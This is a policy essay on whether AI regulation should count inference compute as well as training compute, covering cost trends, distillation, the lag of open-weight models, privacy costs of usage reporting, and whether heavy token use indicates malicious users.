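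Legislators would have to lower the American threshold by a factor of about 126, to 8×10^23 FLOP, to fully offset a 1,000-fold increase in inference. That would cover far more models than legislators intended, since hundreds had passed 10^23 FLOP by the end of 2024. Financial tests like Anthropic's would keep the number of companies covered small, but like Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test, they would miss small firms with capable models.

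## Does capability bought with inference spread less easily?

No workable training threshold can cover every model that heavy inference might make dangerous. How much that matters depends partly on how easily the extra ability spreads. Ord argues that ability gained from inference spreads less easily than ability gained from training, because everyone who obtains the model has to pay for the inference again. If so, the systems that a training threshold misses are also the hardest to pass around, and legislators have less reason to count inference compute.

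### Paying every time

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Ord compares training to sending an employee through school and university, and inference to giving that employee more time for each job. The education is a one-time expense, while the extra time costs money on every job.

Someone who downloads or steals a model's weights gets all the capability it gained from training. But if the model needs 100 attempts at each problem to perform at its best, they have to supply the compute for all 100 attempts. Ord calls this "bring your own compute".

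Relying on more inference also limits how many copies of a model can run at once. A developer that has finished training a model can use the same chips to run it, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, estimates that they could run "millions" of copies. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* considers a developer that reaches a level of ability by using 100 times as much inference instead of more training. The developer's chips can then do only 1% as many tasks, so chips that could have run a million copies can run only 10,000 at the same speed, or a million that each take 100 times as long.

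Capability gained through training also adds to the cost of each use, because larger models cost more to run. Ord told 80,000 Hours that replacing a tenfold increase in pre-training with inference makes each use about ten times as expensive. The rules of thumb from earlier sections give nearly the same answer. Matching ten times the training takes about 27 times the inference, while a model with ten times the training has about 3.2 times as many parameters and costs 3.2 times as much per token. Using inference instead of training therefore makes each use about 8.4 times as expensive (27 ÷ 3.2).

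### One task and ten thousand

Suppose a task costs a hypothetical $1 if the ability is in the weights and $100 if the user has to buy it with inference. The times below assume that the 100-billion-parameter model from earlier sections runs on a single A100 chip at full speed and writes either one 10,000-token reply or 100 such replies.

| | Ability in the weights | Ability bought with inference |
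| --- | --- | --- |
| Price of one task | $1 | $100 |
| Price of 10,000 tasks | $10,000 | $1 million |
| Time for one task | 6 seconds | 11 minutes |
| Time for 10,000 tasks | 18 hours | 74 days |

A gang that sends 10,000 personalised scam messages and earns an average of $20 from each makes a profit of $190,000 if each message costs $1 to generate, but loses $800,000 if each costs $100. Someone who wants the answer to one question about a pathogen pays $100 instead of $1, which would hardly discourage anyone.

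The gang resembles the people Leicht describes in *The Politics of Inference Scaling*. Leicht expects most people who misuse AI to have little money, and to be willing to run a cheap local model but not to build expensive infrastructure. If the best results need a lot of inference, these people have to use a few large services, which are fairly good at blocking misuse and have commercial and legal reasons to do so. Leicht thought this was good news, but only for the short term. The essay appeared soon after OpenAI announced o3, when the most impressive results cost thousands of dollars per task.

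Ord argued in a February 2025 paper that open-weight models could become less dangerous overall if they needed a lot of inference. The October report makes a weaker version of this argument, with an exception for people who need only a few good answers, such as how to get access to chemical or biological weapons. Inference scaling helps these people because more models can reach the level of capability they need.

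In the interview, Ord also imagined a well-resourced group using its own chips to make weak open weights powerful, but wondered whether such a group would just train its own model. That depends on how many tasks it has. It wouldn't train a model for a single task, but if it could train the ability into a model for $7 million, the price of the chips for a run of 10^25 FLOP, it would save $99 on each task and recover the cost after about 70,000 tasks.

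Some results can also be reused. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, hacked six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It studied security patches that had not yet reached users and worked out how to attack the flaws they fixed. A criminal could use the same attack program on any of Firefox's more than 200 million users who had a vulnerable version, without paying the $1,000 again. A gang sending scam messages, by contrast, has to pay for new inference each time it writes to someone.

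### How long $100 stays $100

Inference that costs thousands of dollars today may soon cost much less. In December 2024, o3 scored 88% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, at roughly $4,500 per puzzle. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* estimated that a person would solve one for about $5, and expected the cost of AI to fall dramatically within months or years. GPT-5.2 came out a year later, and *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3* calls its efficiency gains "stark".

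In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured this trend more broadly. For each model, they multiplied the number of tokens it used on a benchmark by the lowest price any provider charged per token. They estimated how the cost of a given score changed between April 2024 and November 2025. This method suits capability gained through inference because it includes the cost of long reasoning, even when each token is cheap.

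The price of achieving a given score fell by a factor of about five to ten each year among the models that offered the best value at the time. If prices fall by a factor of r each year, they take log 100 / log r years to fall a hundredfold.

| Yearly fall in price | Where the rate comes from | Time from $100 to $1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.7 times | Models with the lowest scores on science questions | 8.7 years |
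| 3 times | Better algorithms alone | 4.2 years |
| 5 times | Low end of the main estimate | 2.9 years |
| 10 times | High end of the main estimate | 2 years |
| 31 times | Models with the highest scores on science questions | 1.3 years |

A newly impressive ability would probably start near the bottom row, since the price of the highest scores fell fastest. But the estimates are uncertain. On GPQA Diamond, the science test, the main estimate is that the price falls by a factor of 5.3 a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.4 to 11.5. Across that interval, the hundredfold fall would take between just under two years and just over five. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on real software problems and is the test closest to hacking, Gundlach and colleagues had too little data to rule out a rise in price.

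Other estimates of the price decline are much higher. Gomes cites Epoch AI's finding that prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, and by about 40 for mid-range performance. At a factor of 40 a year, something that costs $100 would cost $1 after 15 months. Gundlach and colleagues think their figures are lower partly because Epoch AI measured the price per token, which doesn't account for how many more tokens newer models use. Capability bought with inference depends on using more tokens, so the lower figures are probably the better guide.

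Some of the fall in price comes from competition between sellers, which doesn't help someone who runs an open-weight model on their own chips. The price of using the best-value open models, which should be closer to the cost of running them, fell by a factor of about 4.6 a year. At that rate, the hundredfold fall would take about three years.

Cheaper inference doesn't necessarily change the ratio between the two columns of the invented example. If all inference became 100 times cheaper, the $100 task would cost $1 and the $1 task would cost a cent. But the gang earns $20 from each message, so it still breaks even once the price falls from $100 to $20, which takes between eight months and a year at the main estimate.

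The newest capabilities keep getting more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best model on each benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, as models grew and reasoned for longer. In Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, Jean-Stanislas Denain agrees with Ord that harder tasks bring large inference costs, which a company can't spread over more customers as it can with training costs, but argues that the cost of any fixed capability falls fast.

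Each new ability can arrive at a high price and become affordable within a few years, by which time a newer, more expensive one has appeared. Ord adds that prices can't keep falling tenfold forever and will reach a floor at some point. Nobody knows whether that will happen while the systems are still too expensive for most tasks.

### Moving the ability into the weights

A developer can also remove the extra cost through distillation. The developer has the model try each problem 100 times, keeps the best answer, and trains the model to produce that answer on the first try. At the invented prices, producing answers to 100,000 problems this way costs $10 million. If the training works perfectly, each later task costs $1 instead of $100, so the developer recovers the $10 million after about 100,000 tasks. Anyone who copies the new weights gets the ability without paying that amount.

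The clearest demonstration is AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which Ord describes. Its neural network suggested moves for a given position. A search program used the network thousands of times to look ahead, which produced much better moves, and the developers then trained the network to predict the search's moves. They repeated this after every 25,000 games, for 29 million games in total.

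By the end of training, AlphaGo Zero's network had an Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) of 3,055 without search. The best human players are rated in the low 3,000s. With search, AlphaGo Zero's rating was 5,185. Distillation had put a professional's skill into the weights, but search at inference still added more than 2,000 points, a gap so large that the weaker player would almost never win a game.

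A game of Go has a clear winner, which makes it easy to tell whether the search has found better moves. Ord thinks the method might work for language models in mathematics and programming but not elsewhere, and wrote in October 2025 that nobody had yet seen a lab repeat the whole cycle successfully with one. Completing the cycle once is easier, and reports suggest that OpenAI trained o3 partly on data from many runs of o1.

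Price data give some indirect evidence that developers are putting more ability into the weights. Gundlach and colleagues linked about half of the progress on GPQA Diamond to more expensive inference, but on mathematics and programming, progress was almost as fast when they held the price constant. They suggest that reinforcement learning may be the reason, since it improves a model without directly making it more expensive to run. In one mathematics comparison, 10 cents bought about the same performance as a dollar had three months earlier. At that pace, a hundredfold price gap would close in six months. However, this is a single example, and Gundlach and colleagues don't separate distillation from other improvements.

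### How far behind open models are

A model's capability spreads most widely when anyone can download its weights. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each leading open-weight model's lag from the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025. The true lag could be longer, because companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

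Epoch AI, using a different index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete.

Open-weight models' lag behind the frontier seems to be a little longer for hacking. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's data and tested a newer model, GLM-5.3. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports Lyptus Research's estimate of 5.7 months.

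| Source | What it compares | Lag of open models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raschka | General ability, best open model | 93 days |
| Raschka | General ability, best American open model | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average for 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, mid-2026 | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Hacking, autumn 2026 | 6–7 months |

Anthropic has described one such case. In April 2026, it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it called the first model able to build sophisticated attack programs from start to finish without help, and gave access only to selected organisations. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that an open-weight model with strong abilities of the same kind was available about five months later. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has an interest in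 drawing attention to the dangers of open ones, but five months is in line with the other estimates.

These comparisons include the ability that comes from inference, because the models reason before they answer, but they don't show how much of each model's ability that is. If open models needed far more inference than closed ones to reach the same scores, price could still be a barrier, but the open models are usually cheaper. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much per token as Claude Opus 5.5, according to Simon Willison.

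In AISI's cost comparison, an attempt at a simulated network attack that used 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On shorter tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. This 45-fold difference is much larger than the price trends would predict for five months. However, these figures use advertised prices, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did considerably worse than Opus 4.5 on the long attacks.

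The long attacks also suggest that some abilities are hard to gain by adding inference compute. In a 32-step simulated attack, GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, although it had the same token limit. AISI couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to carry out a long plan.

Abilities take somewhat longer to reach home computers. In 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. Gomes notes that people can run compressed models at home with free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio. A home computer would be slow at 10,000 inference-heavy tasks, but someone with a single task can leave it running for a week.

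Distillation and better open models seem to weaken the barrier faster than falling prices alone would. An ability found only in closed models today will probably reach open-weight models within three to seven months, and perhaps home computers within about a year.

### Would a training threshold catch the result?

While an ability is still expensive, few people can afford to use it at scale, so a law that doesn't cover inference-boosted systems misses fewer harmful uses. The delay also helps regulators. Ord points out that expensive systems could be available for safety research and demonstrations to policymakers before they are cheap enough to transform society. A regulator that tested a model with 100 times the usual inference might learn which abilities criminals could afford two or three years later.

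Leicht warns against relying on the delay when writing laws. Opponents of regulation could cite high inference costs as a reason to exempt open-weight models. Legislators who agreed would be basing rules that last several years on prices that might last only one or two, and Leicht doubts they would update the law in time.

Once a developer distils the ability into a model, the question is whether that model's training compute is above the threshold. Suppose the developer of the 100-billion-parameter model, which took 9×10^24 FLOP to train, distils the 100,000 solved problems into it. Each solution takes 100 attempts of 2×10^15 FLOP. The EU counts the failed attempts as well as the successful ones:

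generating the solutions = 100,000 × 100 × 2×10^15 = 2×10^22 FLOP

training on the solutions = 6 × 10^11 parameters × 10^9 tokens = 6×10^20 FLOP

new total ≈ 9.02×10^24 FLOP

The total is still below the EU's threshold of 10^25 and far below the American threshold of 10^26. The developer would need almost five million solved problems to cross the EU's threshold. A small amount of distillation can therefore make a model much cheaper to use for difficult tasks without changing its legal status.

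Epoch AI's data suggest that capable open models have often been below these thresholds. The table shows Epoch's estimates of training compute and its index of general ability. The average gap between open and closed models on that index was 8 points in 2026.

| Model | Weights | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Open | December 2025 | 4.2×10^24 | 146 |
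| Kimi K2.5 | Open | January 2026 | 5.8×10^24 | 148 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Closed | February 2025 | 3.3×10^25 | 142 |
| Grok 4 | Closed | July 2025 | 5×10^26 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | Closed | August 2025 | 6.6×10^25 | 150 |

Kimi K2.5 did slightly better than Grok 4, which came out six months earlier and used about 86 times as much training compute, although Epoch AI calls its estimate of Grok 4's training compute speculative. Kimi K2.5 also scored about a point higher than o3, which came out nine months earlier and made inference scaling famous. The data don't show how much of Kimi K2.5's performance came from distillation, and better algorithms and training data could explain a lot of it.

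Newer open models may be above 10^25 FLOP of training compute, but Epoch AI gives no figure for several released after Kimi K2.5. According to Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*, DeepSeek-R1 got close to the frontier because DeepSeek adopted reasoning quickly, whereas Kimi K3 did so by scaling up known ingredients such as data and training environments. If open-weight developers keep scaling up this way, a training compute threshold will cover more of their best models.

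An inference threshold wouldn't cover a distilled model, but a lower training threshold might. A training threshold of 10^24 FLOP would cover all five models in the table, while the EU's threshold covers only the three closed models and the American one covers only Grok 4.

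## Can inference be counted without monitoring users?

Unlike a lower training threshold, an inference threshold requires some information about a model's users. How much depends on what companies must legally count.

### One token or one request

In the conversion rule that Pistillo and Villalobos propose, the baseline for one request is about 10^11 FLOP for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP. They don't show how they got this figure, but a standard rule of thumb allows a check. A developer that balances model size against data uses about 20 training tokens per parameter, which gives:

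training compute = 6 × parameters × (20 × parameters) = 10^24 FLOP

parameters ≈ 91 billion

compute per token ≈ 2 × 91 billion ≈ 1.8×10^11 FLOP

The baseline therefore covers about one token. An ordinary reply of 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 words, takes 1.8×10^14 FLOP, which is more than 1,000 times the baseline. This calculation is not in the paper. If 1,000 times the baseline is equivalent to 100 times the training compute, the rule would treat the model as if it had been trained with 10^26 FLOP whenever it writes a page of text. By the same arithmetic, any model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP would cross the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in ordinary use, and there are hundreds of such models.

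Pistillo and Villalobos almost certainly didn't intend this. The experiments they cite compare one complete attempt at a problem with many attempts. In one of them, ten times as many attempts helped about as much as five times the training compute. That suggests the baseline is a whole reply. For a 1,000-token reply, 1,000 times the baseline would be a million tokens instead of a thousand.

A legislator who chose this reading would still have to decide how long a normal reply is. If the legislator picks 1,000 tokens, a model that routinely reasons for 10,000 tokens uses ten times that many even when no one has requested extra reasoning. Long prompts also increase compute, though the model may hardly reason. If someone uploads a 300-page contract and asks when it expires, the model processes about 200,000 tokens to give a one-line answer, which takes 200 times the compute of a 1,000-token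 reply.

### Caches and chains of agents

Counting tokens and counting FLOP can also give very different results. Providers often cache prompts, storing the intermediate results of processing a prompt and reusing them when the same text comes in again. Suppose an agent sends the same 50,000 tokens of program code with each of 300 calls to a 100-billion-parameter model. Processing the code takes 3×10^18 FLOP without a cache but only about 10^16 with one, because the computer does the work once.

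According to Ansari, OpenAI's standard cache lasts five to ten minutes without use and an hour at most. The same job could therefore use more compute if the programmer paused long enough for the cache to expire. A law that counted tokens would avoid this problem, but it would treat 15 million tokens of mostly repeated text as if the computer had processed all of it.

Inference is harder to count when agents call other agents. An agent on one company's servers might ask a second company's agent to search for documents, and that agent might ask a third to translate them. Each company sees only the requests it receives, so nobody can add up the inference used for the whole task unless each request carries an identifier for it. Ansari considered including a method for tracking such chains in a survey of governance tools, but dropped it because none of the four providers in the study offered one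 and at most one academic source described it. People can also divide a task among several accounts or providers, so each record shows only part of it.

### What providers already record

A single provider's records of its own requests are fairly good. Ansari reviewed the technical documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and more briefly Amazon's, as it stood in May 2026.

| Record | What the documentation shows |
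| --- | --- |
| Tokens per request | All four providers record them for billing |
| Reasoning tokens | Anthropic and OpenAI report them separately from the visible answer |
| Cached tokens | Anthropic reports when a request fills the cache and when it reads from it |
| Account | All four can trace requests to an account; Anthropic collects identity documents in some circumstances |
| Region | Amazon and Google can log it; Anthropic lets customers choose between the US and anywhere; OpenAI has no regional monitoring on its standard platform |
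| Retention | OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default; Google keeps its own for 90 days, or 60 for some of the most capable models |

Separate figures for reasoning tokens would solve the problem of the long contract, because a law could count the reasoning and ignore the prompt. The regional records show where a request entered the system and where the provider sent it, but the chips that processed it may be somewhere else.

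How long providers keep records matters because regulators often start investigating months after the event. Billing totals probably survive that long, but logs that a provider deletes after 30 days don't. Some approved OpenAI customers have also arranged for the company not to keep their prompts and replies. A law that required detailed records would take that option away.

These records are part of a larger survey, in which Ansari rated 20 tools for monitoring, verifying or restricting inference. Ansari rated 15 of them "currently deployable", meaning that a major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially. Two more could become deployable within two to three years, two need perhaps five to ten years of research, and one, measuring the energy used by each request, is rated "speculative". A second person independently rated seven of the tools, agreeing with Ansari on five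 and giving the other two ratings that were one step more cautious.

Ansari warns that a regulator can't necessarily rely on a technology just because it can be deployed. Token counts, for example, come from the provider, which could report false ones to hide its usage. Another of the 15 tools is reporting on a model's capabilities, but no provider cryptographically signs the test results, and OpenAI's service was due to shut down on 30 November 2026.

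Ansari also rated how well the tools work against people who try to evade them. Thirteen of the 20 work adequately against an ordinary user with few resources, but only three do against a user with the resources of a state, and none does if the state runs the model on its own servers. The study's main result is therefore good evidence that cooperative companies could report their inference, but poor evidence that a regulator could catch a dishonest one. The ratings also cover only commercial providers, so they leave out people who run models on their own hardware.

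### Four levels of intrusion

How much a rule intrudes on users depends on how much detail the authority needs in reports. This varies a lot among the forms of inference threshold described earlier.

| What the authority receives | Example | Rules that could work with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company totals | All tokens a company's models processed last month | A total per company or per model |
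| Account totals | The names of customers above a limit, with their usage | A total per user |
| Task records | Which requests belong together, and how much reasoning each took | A limit per task, including the conversion rule |
| Content | Prompts, replies and reasoning | No limit needs it, but deciding whether the use is harmful usually does |

A provider's total inference compute reveals almost nothing about individuals, although a small provider with one large customer would in effect be reporting on that customer. Account totals can show that a law firm used ten times as much compute this month as last, but not why. The provider can add up each customer's accounts itself and report only the few customers above the limit. But it has to know who those customers are and whether two accounts belong to the same one.

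Task records reveal more, because the timing and length of a company's searches could suggest when it is preparing a lawsuit or a new product, even if nobody reads them. These records are also difficult to produce without examining the content of requests. A provider could ask customers to label the requests that belong to one task, but anyone who wanted to stay below the limit would label them as separate tasks. Without reliable labels, the provider has to look for requests with similar text.

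A per-task limit best fits the argument for an inference threshold, but enforcing one would require monitoring users, which is a serious problem for the threshold's supporters. The compute totals that can be collected with the least intrusion on users are also the least informative about what a system can do. The main exception is the proposal to classify a model by the largest inference budget its developer sells, which requires no user records.

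A user who crossed a limit would also have to be investigated, because token counts don't show what the tokens were used for. Suppose two customers each run an agent for 300 calls to look for flaws in a bank's software, one working for the bank and the other planning to rob it. Their token counts are the same, so an investigator would need to see their prompts to tell them apart. The prompts may look much the same too, in which case the investigator would need to see the contract with the bank. Caputo's proposal for reporting heavy users includes this kind of investigation. Its exemption for trusted customers would reduce the number of investigations, but someone would have to check those customers first.

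Companies already inspect some content for their own purposes. Google, for example, logs prompts and replies for 60 days when customers use designated models such as Claude Mythos through its cloud service, regardless of Anthropic's own retention practices. An inference law might change what the government can access. Ansari describes monitoring individual requests as "closer in legal architecture to communications surveillance than to financial reporting", and considers it unresolved whether privacy laws in Europe and the United States would allow monitoring detailed enough to be useful.

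### Checking the customers of cloud companies

American cloud companies and civil-liberties groups have already had a similar argument about a milder proposal. To stop foreign hackers from renting American servers, Executive Order 13984 directed the Department of Commerce in January 2021 to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 later extended the idea to AI.

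The U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) proposed a rule under both orders. As the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) explains, cloud companies would have had to run a customer identification programme and report foreign customers' transactions that could result in a large AI model with potential for malicious hacking. The reporting duty covered training, so companies would not have had to report how much a customer ran a finished model.

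The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), whose members are mostly small and medium-sized cloud, hosting and domain-name companies, argued that a provider can't tell which customers are foreign without checking all of them, Americans included. It said the government shouldn't make everyone "get a license to use the Internet". The coalition also thought the department's estimate of 20 minutes and $39 per check was far too low. It cited a 2022 survey in which banks took 31 to 210 days and spent $500 to $4,500 on each customer review. These figures are best read as an upper limit, because banks probably have to check much more than a cloud company would, and the survey comes from Fenergo, which sells software for such reviews.

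A stronger objection was that the checks might not work. The coalition quoted a 2023 report by the president's advisory committee on telecommunications security, which concluded that verifying foreign customers' identities "would be unlikely to decrease" the abuse of American infrastructure. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) likewise called such checks ineffective, as well as costly and hard on small businesses, and wanted the government to revise or rescind the 2021 order. Friedman (2024), in *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*, reports that Microsoft asked for narrower rules that would collect less data.

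Civil-liberties groups worried more about what would happen to the data. CDT (2024), a digital-rights organisation, supported the goal of keeping foreign hackers off American servers but objected to reporting subscribers' information to the government. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* warned that large stores of customer data would attract government demands and hackers. ITIF, a think tank that also shared the government's aim, raised a similar privacy concern in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) and feared that American cloud companies would become less competitive.

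Some of these objections are stronger against an inference threshold. A rule based on totals per user would need the same identities plus a record of each customer's usage, and it would probably cover domestic customers as well. The objection about cost is weaker, because AI companies already bill by the token and the threshold could exempt small accounts from identity checks. The advisory committee's doubts also don't apply directly, because someone running a model at an enormous scale is harder to overlook than a hacker who needs only a cheap server for a few hours.

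The department doesn't appear to have issued a final version of the 2024 rule or formally withdrawn it. The duty to report training runs lost its basis when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110.

### The November 2026 rule

A newer rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), goes further for some customers. It took effect on 19 November and is meant to stop companies from China and other countries under American arms embargoes from renting abroad the chips they can't buy. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre they know will provide a significant volume of computing to such companies. Chip exporters and data centres must investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners.

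Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as a "total processing performance" of 12 million, added up across data centres that work as one. A chip's total processing performance is roughly its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. About 2,400 A100 chips would reach the limit, and at full speed they could perform 2.4×10^25 FLOP in a year.

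This rule is the closest American law comes to restricting inference by quantity, because it applies whether a customer uses the chips to train a model or to run one. But it counts the capacity a data centre supplies, so nobody has to record tokens or tasks. A regulator could restrict heavy domestic inference the same way and learn only which companies rent a lot of chips. Like any capacity limit, though, it would indicate little about what a customer's system can do.

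The rule's exemption for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, also depends on how chips are used. The bureau exempts these systems because it doesn't consider them the same threat to national security. A data centre that relies on the exemption needs to know what its customer's chips are doing and notice if that changes, because the rule covers changes of use after the original export, according to Morrison Foerster. Companies can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, and data centres that already serve these customers have 90 days from the effective date to get a licence.

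### Powers that outlast their reason

Leicht has a different worry about surveillance, that it may outlast its usefulness. As long as the best results require a large cluster of chips, a government can watch everyone who gets them by watching a few clusters. That makes surveillance easier, and also more tempting, because it might prevent misuse for a while. Once costs fall, people can get the same results elsewhere, and the surveillance stops working. But governments, Leicht writes, "aren't usually very good at giving up surveillance and enforcement capability."

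The first half of this argument fits the price data well. If the cost of a given ability falls a hundredfold in two to three years, a monitoring system could lose much of its purpose soon after the government finished building it. Leicht gives no evidence for the second half, and recent American rules on computing have often been short-lived. The November rule formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and nobody enforced. These examples don't settle the matter, because the government had not yet built anything that officials depended on. A law that expired after three years unless renewed would answer part of the objection, if legislators didn't renew it automatically.

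### Counting without looking

Supporters of regulation can reply that most of the data already exist. A provider that bills by the token can report a monthly total without collecting anything new. This reply is convincing for company totals but less so for individual customers. People who accept that a company knows how much they use its service may object to a government knowing it too, and a legal duty to keep the records would prevent the company from deleting them.

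Reports can also leave out most customers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an earlier paper by Ansari, describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which cloud companies would track each customer's chip-hours, without looking at the customer's data or code, and set warnings at certain fractions of a legal limit. This works well for customers who rent whole chips, but it can't show whether a month of chip time went into one task or a million.

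A more ambitious idea is to use the hardware to verify the count. Some chips have a trusted execution environment, a sealed area that can sign a statement about which program ran inside it. In principle, a provider could use one to prove that a task stayed within its limit without showing anyone the prompt. Google, Amazon and Nvidia already sell the basic technology, but none of the four providers in Ansari's study offers it for requests to its AI models. Ansari thinks they could within two to three years. Counting operations on the chip itself would take longer. The earlier paper cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and four more years for the chips to become common enough. Nvidia's H100 chips already have operation counters, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against someone determined to cheat.

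Hardware of this kind would make it possible to enforce a per-task limit with much less intrusion, at least where the task stays on one provider's servers. But its signed statements would show only how much compute an agent used, such as 6×10^17 FLOP, and not whether the agent was working for the bank or the robber.

### Operators of open-weight models

All of these replies assume that a company stands between the user and the chips. That is partly true for someone who runs an open-weight model on rented hardware. The cloud company has rental records and can measure the chips' power and network use. Ansari reports that software can identify AI training from such data with 95% accuracy when nobody is trying to hide it. This helps enforce training thresholds, but not a limit on compute per task.

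When people own their chips, there is no billing record and no provider to ask. Ansari concludes that only controls on the hardware could reach them, which would mean putting meters in equipment that belongs to universities or to people at home. That would arguably be more intrusive than reading a cloud company's monthly totals, and it would affect users whom no current law requires to report anything. It would also take years to have much effect, because meters built into new chips can't count inference on the chips people already own.

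## Is heavy use a sign of danger?

Even if a government could count everyone's inference accurately without invading their privacy, the count would be useful only if heavy users were more likely than others to be dangerous. Critics argue that the heaviest users are mostly writing software, doing research or running businesses, so a legal threshold based on usage would mainly affect them.

### Who uses the most

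In June 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company's heaviest token user used about 100 billion tokens a month and someone outside the company used even more (Axios, *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user*, 2026). The hypothetical customer in an earlier section, who gives an agent 1,000 tasks a day, uses about 90 billion a month.

Most people use far less inference compute than the heaviest users. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* notes that only about 5% of ChatGPT's users paid for it in April 2025, and that the free version limited use of the best models. PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Get 80% of Revenue From 1% of Customers* cites OpenAI's own figures, which show that more than 9,000 organisations had each processed over 10 billion tokens through its API, and nearly 200 had passed a trillion.

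Individual users show the same pattern. Hollick's *The asymmetry of token consumption* reports that the top 10% of users at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, used nearly two-thirds of all tokens over four weeks. They differed most clearly from other users in running several agents at once. Among the most engaged users, 87% had started a new agent while another was still working, compared with 25% of users between the median and the 90th percentile.

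Some heavy use comes from workplace incentives. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reports that companies such as Meta and Salesforce encouraged employees to use as many tokens as possible, and that a Meta employee built a dashboard ranking the top 250 users. Meta's staff used over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, partly because of this competition. If all of those tokens had gone to one model trained on 15 trillion tokens, without any caching, the company would have reached Caputo's trigger of 45 trillion in a little over three weeks.

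None of these figures measures how many heavy users are malicious. Nearly all of Cursor's users, heavy or light, are programmers, and its data don't show what their code is for.

### What they use it for

GitHub's rewrite of the software that runs its Copilot agent is one of the better documented cases. *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) reports that agents wrote most of the more than 800,000 lines of new code in about 14.5 weeks, for roughly $120,000 in tokens, or about 15 cents a line. Toub (2026), the engineer who led the project, says in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that such a rewrite "wasn't affordable before agents". *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that Shopify, X and Discord have also begun or finished large rewrites.

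Security work can be just as intensive. Anthropic and its partner Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source software libraries, and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

Anthropic had a team of agents turn the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. The work took a little under two weeks and about six billion output tokens. Generating that many tokens with the 100-billion-parameter model used as an example throughout would take 1.2×10^21 FLOP, 2,000 times as much as the agent task of 300 calls. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) notes that agents have also solved open problems, including the Navier–Stokes problem,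 one of the Millennium Prize problems.

Companies that sell AI publicised most of these projects, so they are not a random sample of heavy use. But they show that a very large total can have an innocent explanation, and that a rule with a low enough threshold and no exemptions would have applied to all of them.

### Five accounts in ten thousand

An invented example shows how hard it is to find rare malicious users this way. An AI company has a million accounts, and ten of them belong to people planning serious harm. The law flags the 1% of accounts that use the most inference. Half of the malicious users are heavy users, so five of the 10,000 flagged accounts are malicious:

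share of flagged accounts that are malicious = (0.5 × 10) / 10,000 = 0.05%

Only one in 2,000 flagged accounts would belong to a malicious user. The line would also miss the other five malicious users. Even if all ten were heavy users, only one in 1,000 flagged accounts would belong to one of them, because malicious users are so rare.

Heavy use is still informative in this example. Only 0.001% of all accounts are malicious, so a flagged account is 50 times as likely to be malicious as an average one. Whether that is useful depends on what the law requires people to do once an account is flagged.

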